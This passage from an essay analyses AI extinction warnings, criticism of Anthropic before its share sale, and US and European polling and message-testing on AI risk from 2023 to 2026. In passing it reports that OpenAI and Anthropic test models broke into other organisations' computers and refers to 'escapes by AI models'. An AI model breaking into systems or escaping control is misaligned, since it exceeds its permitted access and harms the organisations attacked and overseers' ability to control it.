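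Technology shares fell after the Democrats won Congress, which is weak evidence against regulatory capture. If investors had expected stricter rules to protect the largest companies, those companies' shares should have held up or risen. But a Democratic Congress might change many things besides AI regulation, and Anthropic was not yet publicly traded.

To separate the effect of warnings from the effect of revenue and new products, researchers could randomly assign investors to read either a warning about extinction or an equally long article about something else, then ask what they would pay for shares in an AI company. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. This supports the first step in Serazio's argument, that warnings make AI seem more powerful. But Hoes and Gilardi measured AI's perceived power to do harm, and people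 may well think AI is more dangerous without wanting to invest in it.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before the flotation, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It said Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments to pause that the company had dropped in February. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, and by 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

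The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different complaints. A safety researcher may think Anthropic's warnings are correct and that the company is ignoring them, while someone who wants faster progress may think the warnings are false and object to the hypocrisy. Both could agree that the company's words and actions did not match.

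The same organisation published the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed. If it had been trying to promote Anthropic or win the company favourable rules, it would have been unlikely to call Anthropic unsafe the day before a record share sale. This is some of the best evidence that at least part of the safety movement is independent of the companies. The criticism doesn't appear to have hurt Anthropic much, since the shares rose the next day.

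Anthropic has long argued that being among the leaders gives it influence it would otherwise lack. Hashim describes part of this as a "seat at the table in Washington", from which Anthropic can argue for rules strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. The October draft was a chance to use that influence. If Anthropic uses it to ask for less than others are already proposing, the need for influence is a weak reason to keep racing.

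### A warning can be profitable and correct

Even conclusive proof that executives profit from warnings would be little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that a professor with nothing to sell has a 60% chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The professor's warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's estimate to 25%. If an executive who profits from alarm has a 90% chance of giving the warning in either case, the executive's warning should leave the listener's estimate at 10%.

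It should not fall below 10%. People who dismiss the danger because AI companies benefit from talking about it are treating worthless evidence as evidence of safety, and they still have to consider the professor.

Seymour also makes a separate argument about the danger itself, writing in Jacobin that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He accepts that researchers may find it useful to describe a model as if it wanted something, but says people who predict extinction treat this description as a real cause that could generate further goals, such as self-preservation. A system can do harm without wanting to, as a broken thermostat does when it overheats a house, so this is a good objection only to the view that AI must have feelings or desires to be dangerous. The OpenAI test models that broke into other organisations' computers did so whether or not they had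 goals in Seymour's sense, and a forecast of worse incidents depends on what such systems do.

Several writers who distrust the companies still take the danger seriously. Eight days before it ran Seymour's article, Jacobin published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Garrison Lovely describes existential risks as real and as a reason to confront the industry's concentrated power. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* draws the conclusion in its title. A company using warnings as marketing would not hope for either response. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* calls the proposed slowdown at least a somewhat good development, while acknowledging that the companies might be overextended or trying to avoid stricter rules.

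The suspicion can still do harm. Jones believes that rogue AI could help build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. But he has heard years of dramatic predictions from people with something to sell, and he writes that when a new catastrophe arrives, he can't tell "whether it's actually catastrophic or whether an IPO lurks around the corner". A legislator with the same difficulty has a good reason to fund tests by people who own no shares in the companies.

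## What polls and message tests show about public opinion, 2023 to 2026

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans took warnings about AI seriously, but few trusted the people giving them. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that only 26% of the 2,000 or more adults in a September Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible because people can believe someone's warning about a danger without trusting that person to deal with it.

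### One question, asked since 2023

Pollsters have seldom repeated a question about AI for long enough to show a trend, as Our World in Data points out. An exception is the polling company YouGov, which has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults this question on 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter was released, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults on 20 November, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, 43% were. The figure was 39% in YouGov's 2024 survey, and 36% among 1,110 adults at the end of that year, as reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Samples of one or two thousand people can easily be off by two or three points, so each smaller drop could be chance, but the overall fall of ten points is too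 large for that.

Concern therefore started high and gradually fell. The series begins after the pause letter, so we can't tell how much the letter had raised concern. The fall continued through a year that included the Seoul summit, Aschenbrenner's essay and the fight over California's SB 1047, which suggests that events very important to people who follow AI policy mattered very little to anyone else.

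By September 2026, liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, a split the national average does not show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% that month, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their change alone would add nearly five points to the national figure. Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, so fear of extinction is not inherently left-wing. By 2026 a Republican president was promoting AI and calling the warnings a hoax, which may have kept his supporters' concern from rising with everyone else's.

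The start of the rise is harder to date. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, 54% described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned. The public's general mood had hardly changed from two years earlier, when the figures were 54% and 49%. It had apparently shifted by late June. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey from 22 to 28 June, found that Americans had grown more concerned over the years, that young adults' concern was still climbing, and that more people were worried about losing jobs. Both surveys were conducted before Jacob Coxon resigned in September, so his resignation can't explain the rise they found.

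The September warnings may have added to the concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) takes its title from the main finding of a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September. But Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers changed little, with 53% expecting more harm in September. A week of headlines about extinction could make people more worried about extinction without changing their views on AI in daily life.

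Some opinions also worsened when extinction was not much in the news. In March 2025, 43% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, and later that year YouGov found 50%, probably because people had caught chatbots making mistakes. The share of workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI stayed at 34% or 35% in four surveys from July 2023 to 2025, despite constant predictions of mass unemployment. Across these surveys, concern neither rose steadily nor simply followed publicity. The clearest sign that publicity matters is that concern about extinction slowly declined after the spring of 2023, when the warnings became less prominent.

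### The polls of autumn 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, soon after the companies' leaders had called for a slowdown. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed it.

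The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

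Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the same poll, reports a less quoted result, that slightly fewer than half of adults gave competing with China the same importance rating. Politicians who cite China as a reason not to regulate AI are appealing to a goal that the public ranks well below human control. Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with China, so the argument may work better with the voters those politicians most need.

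CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's result, because someone can be afraid of rogue agents but more afraid of criminals, and Quinnipiac made people choose between the two. CBS also found optimism about scientific advances and a public that wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

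### How the wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI varies with the question. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on a poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos in which a third saw a high risk of extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which just over a quarter thought it likely.

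| Poll | When, in 2026 | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | Their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, reported by Landymore | September | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds said at least "moderate" |
| ABC News | Published 21 October | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% said "high" |
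| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |

These results could all come from the same people. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well be somewhat concerned about it and might call the chance moderate, but would not call the risk high or extinction likely. Quinnipiac and Politico would count that person among the worried, and the other two would not. The word "concerned" is especially ambiguous because it mixes likelihood with severity, which is why Hoes and Gilardi asked about the two separately. When YouGov first asked its question in 2023, a commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, thought the wording probably biased the answers, though he considered the company reputable.

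Many people also call doomsday scenarios likely when a pollster suggests them. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine ways humanity might end, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it. But 62% said the same of an act of God, and a quarter said it of an alien invasion. It would be unwise to treat such answers as considered forecasts. The ranking is more informative, and AI was well below nuclear weapons (70%) and world war (67%).

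Poll results also depend on which options people are offered. Politico found that 48% of Americans agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause its development outright. When Quinnipiac offered four choices about what AI companies should do, only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who support a pause when the alternative is to carry on would apparently prefer something milder. Campaigners for a ban and company lobbyists could therefore each cite an accurate figure that supports their position.

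Sponsors may also have an interest in the result. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a firm that sells public affairs and communications advice. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The survey defined such AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, "including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion". The definition is fair, but mentioning strategy and persuasion invites people to imagine being outwitted. Pollsters with less to gain from the subject got similar results, so there is little sign that the firm's interests distorted its findings.

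News organisations also have an interest in striking headlines. Landymore's title refers to terror, which Politico's poll did not measure. Jain's results suggest that many people see a moderate chance that AI will destroy humanity yet feel calm about it.

### Opinion outside the United States

Europeans seem more relaxed than Americans, at least about AI at work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about how to campaign on AI risk, collects several polls from that year. In a European Commission survey, over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively and more than 70% thought they improved productivity, though 84% wanted careful management. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Trippenbach and colleagues note that workers generally have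 stronger legal protection in the European countries. Americans also have more reason to worry because they can lose their health insurance along with their jobs.

However, one poll was about tools at work and the other about permanent mass unemployment, and Americans might sound more cheerful if asked the European question. A better comparison would use the same questionnaire everywhere. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's four authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on human relationships, and only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. But they ranked AI as a problem below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

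YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the week of warnings in September 2026, reports that concern also rose in Britain, as it did in the United States.

### Worried people who vote on something else

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, which means that fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction was likely put AI in their top two.

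Some respondents may not have believed what they told the pollster. Others may have thought their vote would make no difference, which would be understandable, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Climate change presents a similar puzzle. The commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to a survey in which more than half of young people thought humanity was doomed, although support for Europe's green parties had not risen much.

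People in Congress had noticed how little AI mattered to voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. 93% listed inflation, and 6% listed AI or data centres. The answers Jain got from voters a few weeks later showed that the staff were about right. Senators who hear this from their staff have little electoral reason to take on the AI industry, even when most of their voters say they want that.

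Question wording affects how many people call AI an important issue as much as it affects how many say they are concerned about it. In October, an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults found that 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That is almost six times Jain's figure. September's alarm may explain part of the difference, but the October survey also let people name as many issues as they liked. The most common answers were the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

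The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)). Asked to pick the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026)). Only about three in ten chose any other issue, a group that includes health care, immigration, the war and AI.

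AI entered the campaign through data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Brookings explains that because many people blame data centres for higher electricity bills, candidates could combine them with the cost of living in a single complaint about technology companies. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, also report that the share of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year.

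Data centres may have decided some close local contests, but there is no good evidence that they moved many votes nationally, and even less that fear of superintelligence did. CBS concluded that opposition to data centres benefited the Democrats, because most people who opposed the centres voted Democratic. That doesn't follow, because Democrats were already more hostile to AI in nearly every poll, so many of these voters would have chosen the same candidate anyway. The Republicans in the exit polls are a better test. Most of them also opposed having a data centre in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republicans.

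### Which messages move people

Trippenbach and colleagues had argued a year earlier that warnings of extinction would not mobilise the public, because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things they can't connect with their own lives. They describe the existential risks as supported by logic and by leading experts, and they want to build public pressure for rules that would reduce them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Bletchley, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

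To test this, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

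This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as very important. A simple way to score a message is to subtract how often people chose it as least compelling from how often they chose it as most compelling, then divide by how often it appeared. With 15 questions of four messages each, every message appeared about 3,500 times in all. If people had chosen a message as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times, its score would be 700 divided by 3,500, or 0.2.

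Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children did almost equally well, which suggests that the theme mattered more than the phrasing. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the average was about zero.

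The test measures only how the messages compare with each other, because each question produces one winner and one loser and the scores have to balance out at zero. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people eager to call their representatives, or if none had moved anybody. The result therefore shows that extinction persuades less than jobs do, not that it fails to persuade or puts people off. Participants also didn't have to take any action, such as signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme may therefore be less useful to a campaign than its score suggests.

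### Did autumn 2026 bear this out?

The ranking held up fairly well in October, when ABC News and its partners asked how great various risks from AI were. The share answering "high" was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for greater inequality and 33% for extinction. Extinction came last even after weeks of extinction warnings. The poll measured perceived risk, not willingness to act, but the election pointed the same way, since the AI issue voters cared most about was data centers that might be built near their homes.

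Hacking and data centres were not among the six themes. Both had become concrete by the autumn of 2026, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's test models had broken into other organisations' computers that summer and companies were building data centres across the country. This supports the paper's general theory, that people respond to what they can picture, more than its advice to talk about jobs and children. Under this theory, extinction warnings could also become more effective. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, to everyone having seen pictures of Hiroshima. Loss of control may likewise stop seeming abstract after a few more escapes by AI models.

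A message that does badly with the public can still influence a few hundred people who have the power to act, and a test of public mobilisation would miss that effect. Coxon's autumn warning about extinction did not sway the president, but within days it led company leaders to promise outside evaluators and members of the House to ask to stay in session, without waiting for voters to mobilise.

The paper assumes that campaigns about everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the largest risks. Some rules, such as independent testing, would address both, but public pressure over a concrete harm may produce a law about only that harm. The AI measure with the best chance of passing Congress that September dealt with household electricity bills. Similarly, a town that refuses a data centre does not make any model safer, since the company can build elsewhere.

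Neither this test nor Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured whether a warning makes people more likely to support regulation. By 2026 that was perhaps no longer the most useful thing to measure, because 86% of adults already supported independent safety standards and even a very good message could add only a few points. A message could do much more by persuading some of that 86% to base their vote on the issue, but asking people which of four messages they find most compelling gives only weak evidence of whether they will.
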